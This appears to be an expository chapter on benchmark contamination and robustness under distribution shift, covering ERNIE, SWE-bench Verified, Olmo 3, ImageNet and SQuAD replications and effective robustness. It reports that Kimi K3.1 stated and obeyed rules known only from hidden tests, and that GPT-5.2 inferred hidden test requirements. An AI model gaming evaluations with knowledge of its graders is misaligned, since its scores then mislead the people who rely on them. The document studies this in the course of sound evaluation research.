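ERNIE's score on GPQA-Main is a real example of the mixture formula: 0.346 × 0.76 + 0.654 × 0.50 ≈ 0.59. If the leaked questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, recall added about 9 points. The other three models, none of which reproduced a complete GPQA-Main item, scored between 47.5 and 50.9, so ERNIE's score would probably be similar to theirs without the leak. On OpenBookQA, recall seems to have added only about 1 point, since the questions are easy for these models. DeepSeek's model scored 95.8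 with no detected leaks.

Accuracy on "the rest" is also unreliable evidence. ERNIE reproduces OpenBookQA in the order of the test file, which suggests that it trained on the whole file. The 73 remaining items are therefore more likely to be ones it failed to reproduce than ones missing from its corpus. Under a looser rule that requires only the question, the leaked share rises to 89.0 per cent, and ERNIE answered all 55 of the other questions correctly. Those questions may be easy, or ERNIE may have trained on them too.

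HumanEval+ shows how much leakage a search can miss. It has the same 164 questions as HumanEval but more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE recited 98.8 per cent of the questions but matched the HumanEval+ solutions for only 6.1 per cent, so its Anti-Hack score is 78.7, against 3.7 on HumanEval. The score is a lower bound on ability only when the search has found every leak. It is a reasonable penalty for training on test sets, but the reversed ranking mostly reflects how much each model recited.

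### Rules from hidden tests

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents tasks to carry out on a computer's command line and checks the results with tests that the agents can't see. In a report for R40 Research, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) found that in 23.3 per cent of its attempts, Moonshot's model Kimi K3.1 stated rules that exist only in those tests and treated them as part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When a task file contradicted one of the rules, K3.1 still followed the rule.

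*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro. During ordinary work, the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. When the researchers asked the models to list the instructions they had received, K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6. One task is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. The task gives no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

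An automatic judge counted the matches, so the counts may contain errors. Some matches could also be good guesses, since choral voices have conventional ranges. K3's six matches give a rough idea of how many to expect from guessing, and the gap between the models is too large to be the result of guessing.

Comparing K3.1 Pro with K3 also indicates that the exposure happened after pretraining. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the main change was much more reinforcement learning. The two models share a base, so a leak in pretraining would have affected both. During post-training, Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro on text that contained the tests, or the model may have attempted these tasks, or close copies, often enough in reinforcement learning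 to learn which answers earned a reward.

### Leaked fixes and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems taken from open-source Python projects. A model gets the original bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Model developers used the benchmark widely until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI gives two reasons, which affect the score in opposite directions.

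Some of the tests are faulty, which makes scores too low. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Most of the flawed tests require details that the problem never mentions. One imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that names the function something else fails. Others check for extra features that the description omits. About 82 problems are flawed, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge of the tests might score no higher than about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was already 80.9 per cent.

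The fixes have also leaked, which inflates scores. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out anything they had memorized. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem's description and the exact code change when given only the problem's identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint.

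A leak helps a model most when the test is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description does not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software involved, added this parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned that from Django's public release notes without training on the benchmark. Such knowledge is useful to a working programmer, but here it reveals what the hidden test will check.

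This is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the fixes. But OpenAI was looking for the clearest examples, so we can't use them to estimate the share c, or how much of the rise from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over the preceding six months was due to recall. OpenAI concluded that further gains no longer reflect meaningful progress in software development. That conclusion rests at least as much on the faulty tests as on the evidence of recall, because the faulty tests leave little room for improvement by a model that solves the problems without recall.

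### The same problem in different words

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their corpus. They searched all of its post-training data and a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar content. For each test item, they took the 100 closest texts from each of five training datasets and had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. A stronger model rechecked the pairs that the first model accepted.

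Researchers found at least one duplicate for 76 per cent of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP exercise. Published filters would have removed few of these duplicates. The best filter, a search for shared 50-character strings that OpenAI used for GPT-4, caught 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 per cent of the MBPP duplicates. Together, the filters caught 10.9 and 0.6 per cent, respectively.

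Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and they checked only the closest texts. But the first judge also made the opposite error, accepting up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicate pairs in a check against human labels. With hundreds of candidates for each item, even a 1 per cent error rate will usually produce at least one false match. The second check reduces this risk, but a safer figure is 28.4 per cent, the share of CodeForces problems for which the single closest text was a duplicate.

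The result for MBPP also depends on what counts as contamination. The definition includes training items that pose a more general problem than the test item. Any large collection of Python code will contain a function that flattens a list, and a programmer who has read a lot of code will have seen one too. Learning from such duplicates is ordinary learning if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can write common functions, but the duplicates are a problem if people take the score as evidence that the model can solve programming problems unlike those in its corpus.

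To measure the effect on scores, the researchers needed a benchmark with no duplicates in the data. They chose MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles in story form, and wrote duplicates of half its items. In the main experiment they fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 puzzles. They used MBPP to estimate this rate of four duplicates per puzzle per 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 scored 13 to 17 points higher on the half with duplicates than copies trained without the duplicates, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half.

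The models also improved on the other half, although they were given no duplicates of those puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the models improved on MuSR but mostly not on related tests. In a separate experiment with more concentrated training, accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent. Fine-tuning on the most similar non-duplicate texts barely helped.

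The evidence that the gain was shallow is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, a related set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent, when guessing gives about 24. A model that can hardly do a test may not improve on it even if its reasoning has improved. The control for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was a science exam, which tests something else. The closest control was HumanEval for MBPP, since both consist of short Python problems. The duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent, which suggests that the model may have become better at Python.

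"Natural rates" also needs some qualification. Each puzzle was duplicated at a rate that was natural for MBPP, but duplicating 125 puzzles at once made MuSR-style material 5 per cent of the training data. A model trained on so many puzzles of one type, with worked reasoning from a stronger model, will learn how such puzzles usually work, which is very close to training on the test task. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on the unseen half also came from the comparison model getting worse, from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent between the fifth and tenth passes. The results for the two Qwen models are clearer because their comparison models improved and still finished about 10 and 11 points behind.

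### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. With up to about 10 copies, the models solved almost no problems, like those trained on clean text. Near 100 copies, accuracy rose sharply to its maximum.

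The models had learned only to recite solutions, and their accuracy fell to practically zero at every level of contamination when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones, and adding randomness to the choice of tokens cut the accuracy of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

In LeakScale, by contrast, rewording the tasks left the gain almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, and giving the database tables or program functions new names and structures left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. The results probably differ because LeakScale's models only had to connect a key with one of four options, and the rewording kept both. A 344-million-parameter model can't do competition mathematics, so a memorised solution doesn't help it once the problem looks different. A larger model might learn the method from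 the solution as well as memorise the text.

The MATH experiment also used very large amounts of leaked test data. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on roughly 7 billion, so 100 copies made up 2 per cent of its corpus. The same share of a 22-trillion-token corpus would be more than 300,000 copies. Larger models memorise more from fewer repetitions, so the threshold is unlikely to stay at 2 per cent, but a few stray copies on the web would be a far smaller share of the corpus than any that raised accuracy in this experiment.

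### When leaks matter little

There is a serious case that contamination often does little harm, because its effect shrinks as models continue training on fresh text. Bordt and colleagues (2025) found this on multiple-choice tests with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same for MATH, measured by loss. Extra training on fresh text raised heavily contaminated models' loss on the test set, so they were forgetting it. This happened above about 32 copies of the test set for a 34-million-parameter model, and from a single copy upward for a 93-million-parameter model. Developers now train on far more text than these experiments used, which should weaken the effect of old leaks further.

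The effects of leaked items also vary by model and task. In LeakScale, exposure to database tasks helped Gemma 4 31B more than three times as much as Mistral 7B, but Mistral gained more from exposure to Python tasks. Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a measure of contamination by whether models do better on the items it flags. By that standard, a high overlap between corpus and test set may be harmless.

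The argument that models forget leaked test items holds well for items scattered through early pretraining, but poorly for late leaks, because little fresh text follows them. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test set word for word, an error that its developers have since corrected. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hidden rules also date from post-training. ERNIE's recitations show that a base model can finish pretraining with most of a test set still memorised.

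Contamination also does the most harm on hard benchmarks, the ones developers use to compare their best models. Recall adds c(m − g) to the score, which is small when g is already high. ERNIE could recite most of OpenBookQA but gained perhaps one point from it. On GPQA-Main, where its accuracy on the other items was only 50 per cent, a much smaller leak added about nine points.

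## What a fall in score between two test sets shows

When leaked items may have raised a score, the obvious remedy is to test the model on new items. If it scored 85 per cent on the old test and scores 75 on the new one, many people conclude that the old score exaggerated its ability. The full argument has several premises:

1. The model scores lower on the new set than on the old one.
2. The gap is larger than sampling error.
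3. The labels and the scoring are equally reliable in both sets.
4. The two sets are equally hard.
5. So the model generalises less well than the old score suggested.

### How the premises can fail

The first premise fails if the two scores come from different set-ups. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues wanted to retest an old image classifier but found no public code for it. They wrote their own version, which was 17 points less accurate than the published results. If they had compared the published score on the old test with their version's score on a new one, they would have found a large fall that had nothing to do with the test items. Running the same program on both sets, with the same prompt if it is a language model, prevents this error.

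Sampling error affects both scores, so the error of the difference is larger than the error of either. If a model's accuracy is p₁ on n₁ old items and p₂ on n₂ new ones, the standard error of the gap is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

Suppose a model gets 85 per cent of 1,000 old items right and 80 per cent of 200 new ones. The standard error of the fall is about 3 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 5 ± 6 points, which includes zero. New test sets are often this small because people have to write the items.

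The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which may not hold when ten questions share one passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. If items come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten questions per passage and ρ = 0.1, the margin of error is 38 per cent wider. Researchers can allow for this by calculating the margin of error from the groups instead of the individual items.

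Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for correlated items in four benchmarks. They recorded how 8 to 14 language models did on each item, then shuffled each model's results among the items, which kept its average score but broke any link between items. The real results were more alike from item to item than the shuffled ones, although differences in difficulty alone would produce some of this similarity. The researchers then grouped items on which the same models tended to succeed and recalculated the scores, in one version keeping one representative item from each group. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. A ranking can therefore depend on how many items of each kind a benchmark contains, though using fewer items also makes the ranking noisier.

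Ailem and colleagues also weighted the items at random 100,000 times. Accuracy changed by up to 10 per cent on three of the benchmarks, and on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the top two models swapped places about half the time. This is weaker evidence that correlation matters, because random weights have much the same effect as drawing a new sample of items. With 1,200 independent questions and an accuracy of 60 per cent, the standard deviation would be 1.4 points, and the extremes of 100,000 draws would lie about 6 points either side of the average. The top two models on ANLI were probably too close in accuracy for 1,200 questions to show which was better.

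Wrong labels in the new set can also produce a fall. If a model answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly but 5 per cent of the answer key is wrong, it will score about 85.5 per cent. Relabelling the items, or removing the faulty ones, shows how much of the fall the wrong labels explain. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, mention ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. A critic found possible errors in its labels, but models still did substantially worse on it after he accounted for them.

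Equal difficulty is the hardest premise to check, because a low score on the new set could simply mean that the set is harder. Researchers therefore need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models being tested. They usually have people answer both sets, or match the new items to the old ones on some feature that predicts difficulty. Both methods have been important in interpreting the best-known replications. Termite, a newer set of text-to-SQL problems, also comes with a test of how hard people find it.

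### The replicated ImageNet test

ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. By 2019, researchers had been using it to develop image classifiers for almost ten years, which raised a real worry that the best ones worked well only on its particular test images. Recht and colleagues built a new test set meant to match the old one in style and difficulty. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, then paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They did something similar for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories.

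Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and that of AlexNet, a much older neural network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. Sampling error could not explain these drops, because the margin of error with 10,000 new ImageNet photographs was at most 1 point.

Recht and colleagues divide such a fall into three parts. With R̂ for the empirical error on a test set and R for the expected error, as before,

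R̂_new − R̂_old = (R_old − R̂_old) + (R_new − R_old) + (R̂_new − R_new).

The first part is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old test score overstates the model's performance because people tuned or trained the model on that test. The second is the distribution gap, R_new − R_old, which is the effect of any difference between the two sources, including difficulty. The last is sampling error on the new set.

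They attributed most of the fall to the distribution gap. Their measure of difficulty was selection frequency, the share of workers who picked a photograph when asked to find examples of its category. To test its effect, they made three new test sets from the same pool of photographs. Models lost 11.8 points on average on the set that best matched ImageNet's selection frequencies and 3.2 points on a set of photographs that at least 70 per cent of workers had picked. They gained 2.1 points on the set of photographs that workers picked most often. All three sets had correct labels, so the 14-point difference between the first and last came from how the photographs were selected, which can seem like a detail of data cleaning.

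The matched set did not match ImageNet very well. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that only about ten workers saw each photograph, so each selection frequency was a noisy estimate. The Flickr pool also contained many more unclear photographs than ImageNet did. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr photograph than for an ImageNet photograph with the same frequency. They compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping only those that land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they will land heads only about half the time when flipped again.

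The bias shrinks as more workers see each photograph. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that with n workers per photograph the new set is equivalent to a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended difficulty and the rest comes from the unfiltered pool, which the constants α and β describe. With their illustrative values, α = β = 2, and ten workers per photograph, 29 per cent of the set is effectively unfiltered.

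They then had 40 workers look at each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old photographs and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, whereas the original measurements had made the new ones look slightly easier. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Most of the fall therefore occurred because the fourth premise was false. Anyone who writes a matched replica of a language benchmark can make the same mistake by matching items on a noisy measure of difficulty.

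However, Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets. This doesn't contradict the correction, since people can recognise a photograph correctly even if it takes more care. But it means the new photographs were harder mainly for classifiers and for workers in a hurry. Someone who wants classifiers to match a careful person could reasonably count the whole fall against them.

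### Four new tests for SQuAD

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, pairs Wikipedia passages with questions whose answers are phrases in the passage. A model's score is the F1 between the words of its answer and those of a reference answer, averaged over the questions. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, one from Wikipedia and three from other sources. They gave workers the same instructions and interface as the original, so almost nothing changed except the source of the passages. They then ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard, each with its original settings.

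| Source of the new passages | Average fall for models (F1 points) | Fall for people (F1 points) | Gain on the new test per point gained on the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The researchers provided the human scores themselves, practising on 500 questions and then answering about 1,000 from each set. Their scores fell more on the new Wikipedia questions than the average model's did, so the models' small fall isn't evidence that they had overfitted the old test. But on the Amazon questions, XLNet, the best model on the old test, fell from 95.1 to 81.7, while the human score fell from 95.1 to 92.1. If harder questions and faulty labels lower model and human scores equally, they explain 3.0 points of XLNet's 13.4-point fall, and more than 10 points remain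 unexplained.

Miller and colleagues checked several other explanations for the fall. More of the Amazon questions required knowledge of the world to connect the question's wording with the passage's (18.8 per cent, against 8.3 in SQuAD). But reweighting each model's scores on the different kinds of reasoning to match the mix in the Amazon questions explained practically none of the fall. Differences in the kinds of answer and in sentence structure explained only a small part. Removing faulty questions and answers by hand hardly changed the results.

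The scoring rule made more difference for XLNet on the *New York Times* questions. XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 but 40 points of exact match, the share of its answers identical to a reference answer. Standardising the punctuation did not remove the large fall in exact match, and a close variant of XLNet did not show one as large. A report that gave only exact match would have made XLNet look far less robust than one that gave only F1.

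The margins of error are probably too narrow for the new Wikipedia set. Miller and colleagues give an average of ±0.6 points, which is about right for 7,938 independent questions. But these questions come from only 48 articles, or about 165 per article. By the formula for grouped items, even a correlation of 0.02 between questions on the same article would double the margin. The other three sets each draw on 797 to 1,969 articles or posts, so the problem is much smaller there.

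### Rankings and memorised tests

In both replications, the models that did best on the old test mostly did best on the new one too. This is evidence against the idea that they had adapted to the old test. Researchers developed these models over several years, and the later ones came after more rounds of tuning on that test. If the tuning had produced their high scores, they should have lost the most on new items, and some older models should have overtaken them.

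For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both in per cent. Each extra point on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one, so the later models lost a little less than the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 each extra point went with 1.69. On the new Wikipedia questions for SQuAD the figure was 0.92, still close to one for one.

SQuAD also lets us test the argument, because it has both a secret test set and a public development set with answers, which researchers use to check their progress. Models' scores on the two sets agree closely, except for three models that did much better on the development set than their test scores would predict. Their developers had trained them on the development set. So when only some models have trained on a test, the difference between them and the other models is clear.

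A leak that all models share is harder to see. Recht and colleagues concede that if reusing a test raised every model's score by a similar amount, the order would not change. With leaked items the pattern can look even more reassuring. By the formula for recalled items, S = c·m + (1 − c)·g, a model that scores S on the old test will score

g = (S − c·m) / (1 − c)

on equally hard new items. Suppose every model recalls 30 per cent of the old items (c = 0.3) and gets 95 per cent of those right (m = 0.95). Models with old scores of 70.5 and 84.5 per cent would then score 60 and 80 on the new test. The order stays the same, and the better model loses less, just as in the ImageNet replication, although both old scores are inflated.

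This does not undermine the ImageNet result, because the classifiers were trained on photographs separate from the test set. But language models often train on the same web pages, and could easily have seen the same leaked test questions. A preserved ranking is evidence against memorisation only when there is reason to think some models would have memorised more than others. For newly written copies of language benchmarks, such as GSM1k for school mathematics, the size of each model's fall in score is therefore at least as informative as the ranking.

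### Four measures of a fall

Taori and colleagues give an example of two models. Model A scores 80 per cent on the old test and 75 on the new one. Model B scores 90 and 76. Which model is more robust depends on the measure.

The absolute gap is the old score minus the new one, which is 5 points for A and 14 for B. The relative drop divides this gap by the old score, which gives 6 per cent for A and 16 for B. A does better on both measures, even though B scores slightly higher on the new test. The relative drop also ignores guessing. On a test with two equally common answers, a fall from 90 to 75 per cent is a relative drop of 17 per cent, but the model has lost 37.5 per cent of its advantage over a coin toss.

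The worst-group score is the lowest average score of any group of items. A model that scores 92 on Wikipedia questions and 82 on Amazon questions has a worst-group score of 82. A related measure gives each small group of nearly identical items the score of its worst item. Taori and colleagues apply this measure to neighbouring frames of a video, and ROBUST, a benchmark for open information extraction, applies it to rewordings of a sentence.

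*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar score for contrast sets, which are groups of items that differ slightly but often have different right answers. A model gets credit only if it answers every item in the group correctly. In the paper's tests, Flan-T5, a language model, did much better on the original items than on whole groups. Part of that gap comes from requiring every answer to be right. If a model gets each item right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four items in a group right only 66 per cent of the time. These scores are therefore comparable only between groups of the same size.

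Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, is accuracy on the new test beyond what accuracy on the old one predicts. To make the prediction, researchers test a collection of reference models on both sets and fit a line through the results. They first convert each accuracy p to logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 per cent and grows without limit as p approaches 100. The relation between old and new accuracy is usually closer to a straight line on this scale, and the predictions always lie between 0 and 100 per cent. If x is the old accuracy and β(x) the predicted new one, then

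logit(β(x)) = w·logit(x) + b,

where w and b are the slope and intercept of the line. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new test minus β(x).

Suppose the reference models give w = 1 and b = −0.9. For a model that scores 85 per cent on the old test, logit(0.85) = 1.73. Subtracting 0.9 leaves 0.83, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of about 70 per cent on the new test. If the model scores 76 per cent, its effective robustness is about 6 points. The same line predicts a fall from 60 to 38 per cent for a weaker model and from 95 to 89 per cent for a stronger one, so a stronger model can have a much smaller absolute gap without any effective robustness.

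Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and found that most lay close to the line, including most of those intended to be robust. Some models trained on far more data gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points on four new test sets, but one trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly strong correlations for satellite and wildlife photographs and weaker ones for some other kinds of data, such as tissue images. Without a strong correlation among the reference models, there is no reliable prediction to compare a model's score with.

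A model with high effective robustness can still be less accurate than comparable models. Taori and colleagues also tested classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to an image. On one video test, these classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but were on average 8.5 points less accurate than comparable models without that training. Their effective robustness was high because their accuracy on the standard frames had fallen so far that the line predicted even lower accuracy on the video test.

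### Models with different training data

The reference line has a clear meaning when all the models learned from the same data, but language models rarely did. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. Models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD followed one trend, regardless of size or architecture. Models that received only a prompt, with or without examples, lay well above it. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model prompted with examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

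One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model habits that help only on SQuAD. In support of this, Awadalla and colleagues found that the effective robustness of GPT models fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. But SQuAD is the training distribution only for the fine-tuned models. A prompted model has had little or no practice in SQuAD's style of answer, so its SQuAD score may understate its ability. The line would then predict scores that are too low on the other datasets.

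*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this problem with images. It compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using the replicated ImageNet test as the new test. The YFCC models had higher effective robustness when the old test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models had higher effective robustness when the old test was held-out YFCC photographs. Each group was at a disadvantage on an old test from the same source as the other group's training data, which made its results on the new test look surprisingly good.

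Their solution is to predict the new score from both old tests at once:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b,

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two. Most of the differences then disappeared. Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points when ImageNet was the only old test and 0.0 when the researchers used both. On drawings and other artistic renditions of ImageNet's categories, the share of variation that the prediction explained rose from 22 to 98 per cent.

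Someone who needs to classify drawings, and has only an ImageNet score to go by, should still expect a LAION model to do better than an ImageNet model with the same score. The correction changes how we explain that advantage. It comes from training on a different mix of images, and LAION models are no better at handling images unlike those in their own training data.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires full knowledge of each model's training distribution, so it cannot be used for models with private data. They also note that test sets treated as out-of-distribution may no longer be so for models with very large training corpora. Both problems apply to most leading language models. If such a model lies above the line on a new test, its position doesn't show whether it is robust, is unused to the format of the old test, or has trained on the new one.

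### Suites of public datasets

Writing new test sets takes a lot of work, so researchers have also paired existing datasets. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned models on the training data of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and tested them on 15 other datasets with the same kinds of label. For example, a classifier trained on GLUE's film reviews was tested on reviews from Amazon, Yelp and other sites. Across 21 models, the average relative drop was 20 per cent. The best model, ELECTRA-large, scored 89.2 on GLUE and 74.6 on the other datasets, a relative drop of 16 per cent.

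People scored 81.3 on the GLUE-X test sets, or 80.1 according to the later survey by Yang and colleagues, so even a model as good as people would have scored well below 89. ELECTRA-large's fall of 14.6 points therefore overstates its weakness, and the gap of 6 or 7 points between it and people is a better measure of it. Part of the remaining difficulty probably comes from concept shift between the paired datasets, because their different authors may have drawn the line between a paraphrase and a near-paraphrase, for example, in different places.

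In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), Yuan, Chen and colleagues thought that the two test sets in many of the usual pairs were too similar. A model they trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9 per cent on other Amazon reviews and 92.7 per cent on IMDb film reviews. Gupta and colleagues later found 14 commonly used pairs on which at least one fine-tuned model scored above 90 per cent on the original test and lost no more than 3 points on the other. Researchers can no longer learn much about robustness from such pairs, at least for models this accurate.

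Yuan and colleagues therefore built BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets covering five tasks. Each task has one dataset for training and three for out-of-distribution testing. They compared small models fine-tuned on the training datasets with larger language models that they prompted without fine-tuning. The table gives results for two of the tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, received a few examples from the training dataset in its prompt.

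| Task and test set | Fine-tuned small model | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: Amazon reviews (in domain) | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| Sentiment: DynaSent, partly written to fool models | 47.4 | 77.2 |
| Sentiment: SemEval, posts from Twitter | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| Sentiment: SST, film reviews | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Questions: SQuAD (in domain) | 93.1 | 82.8 |
| Questions: AdversarialQA, written to fool models | 51.2 | 50.8 |
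| Questions: NewsQA, news articles | 63.8 | 50.4 |
| Questions: SearchQA, quiz questions with search results | 37.5 | 64.1 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models do better in domain and prompted models do better out of domain. The first claim holds on nearly all the tasks, but the second has several exceptions, such as NewsQA. The fine-tuned model also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on all three out-of-domain sets for recognising names of people, places and organisations.

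The way they chose the datasets also favours the prompted models. For each source of text, they preferred the dataset on which a model fine-tuned on the training set did worst. This was a reasonable way to build a hard benchmark, but it selects for the weaknesses of fine-tuned models. Choosing the datasets on which GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst might well have given the opposite result.

BOSS also shows that in-domain and out-of-domain scores don't always follow the straight line that effective robustness relies on. As the fine-tuned models got better in domain, their out-of-domain scores usually rose in proportion. But the scores rose slowly at first and then faster on the question-answering sets, fell before rising on ANLI, and only fell on a set of toxic comments altered to fool classifiers. In cases like these, the predicted out-of-domain score depends heavily on which reference models researchers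 include.

For the fine-tuned models in these suites, the reference distribution is still known. The results for prompted models are less clear, because both suites consist mostly of datasets that have been public for years. A web corpus may contain them, and developers often deliberately include such datasets in post-training. Gupta and colleagues note that Flan-T5's instruction data contain the training portions of all but one of the datasets in their contrast-set experiment. A prompted model that was trained on the "new" datasets but not on the "old" one would show little or no fall in score and would look robust.

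Yuan and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results. They write that the only shift anyone can confirm for large language models is a shift over time, which requires test data released after the model's training cutoff.

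## Test data newer than the model

A model's training data cannot include text written after the data was collected. If the corpus ends in June, for example, it cannot contain an exam question that a teacher writes in September. Outsiders know little else for certain about the training data of commercial models, so researchers have relied heavily on dates to choose test data that a model has not seen.

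The teacher's question is an unseen item. It might also depend on an unseen fact, such as who won an election in August, or come from a changed distribution, if the syllabus has changed. Its date nearly guarantees that the item is unseen, but not that the facts or the distribution are new. Most exam questions written in September need the same facts and methods as those written in May. A good score on the September questions is evidence that the model isn't reciting answers, but only weak evidence that it can handle a distribution shift.

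### ChatGPT on reviews and diagnoses from 2022

In early 2023, Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on two datasets from 2022, relying on the dates as evidence that the model had not been trained on them. OpenAI did not yet offer an API for ChatGPT, so the samples were small. For sentiment classification, they took 205,053 customer reviews from the online shop Flipkart and kept the 331 within a narrow range of lengths. For medical diagnosis, they used DDXPlus, which describes about 1.3 million invented patients. They drew 100 patients at random, translated their records from French, rewrote each record as a doctor's questions and the patient's answers, and asked the model to choose the most probable disease.

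They compared ChatGPT with nine other models, all without examples in the prompt. The table gives F1 scores for some of them.

| Model | Flipkart reviews | DDXPlus diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| DeBERTa-L | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| Flan-T5-L | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| BLOOM | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 60.6 | 20.2 |

On the reviews, ChatGPT only tied with DeBERTa-L, a model with 435 million parameters. On the diagnoses, it scored 0.6 points higher than OpenAI's earlier model, but with 100 patients that difference is far too small to show that ChatGPT is better. ChatGPT tended to offer general medical advice instead of a definite answer, which may have lowered its score.

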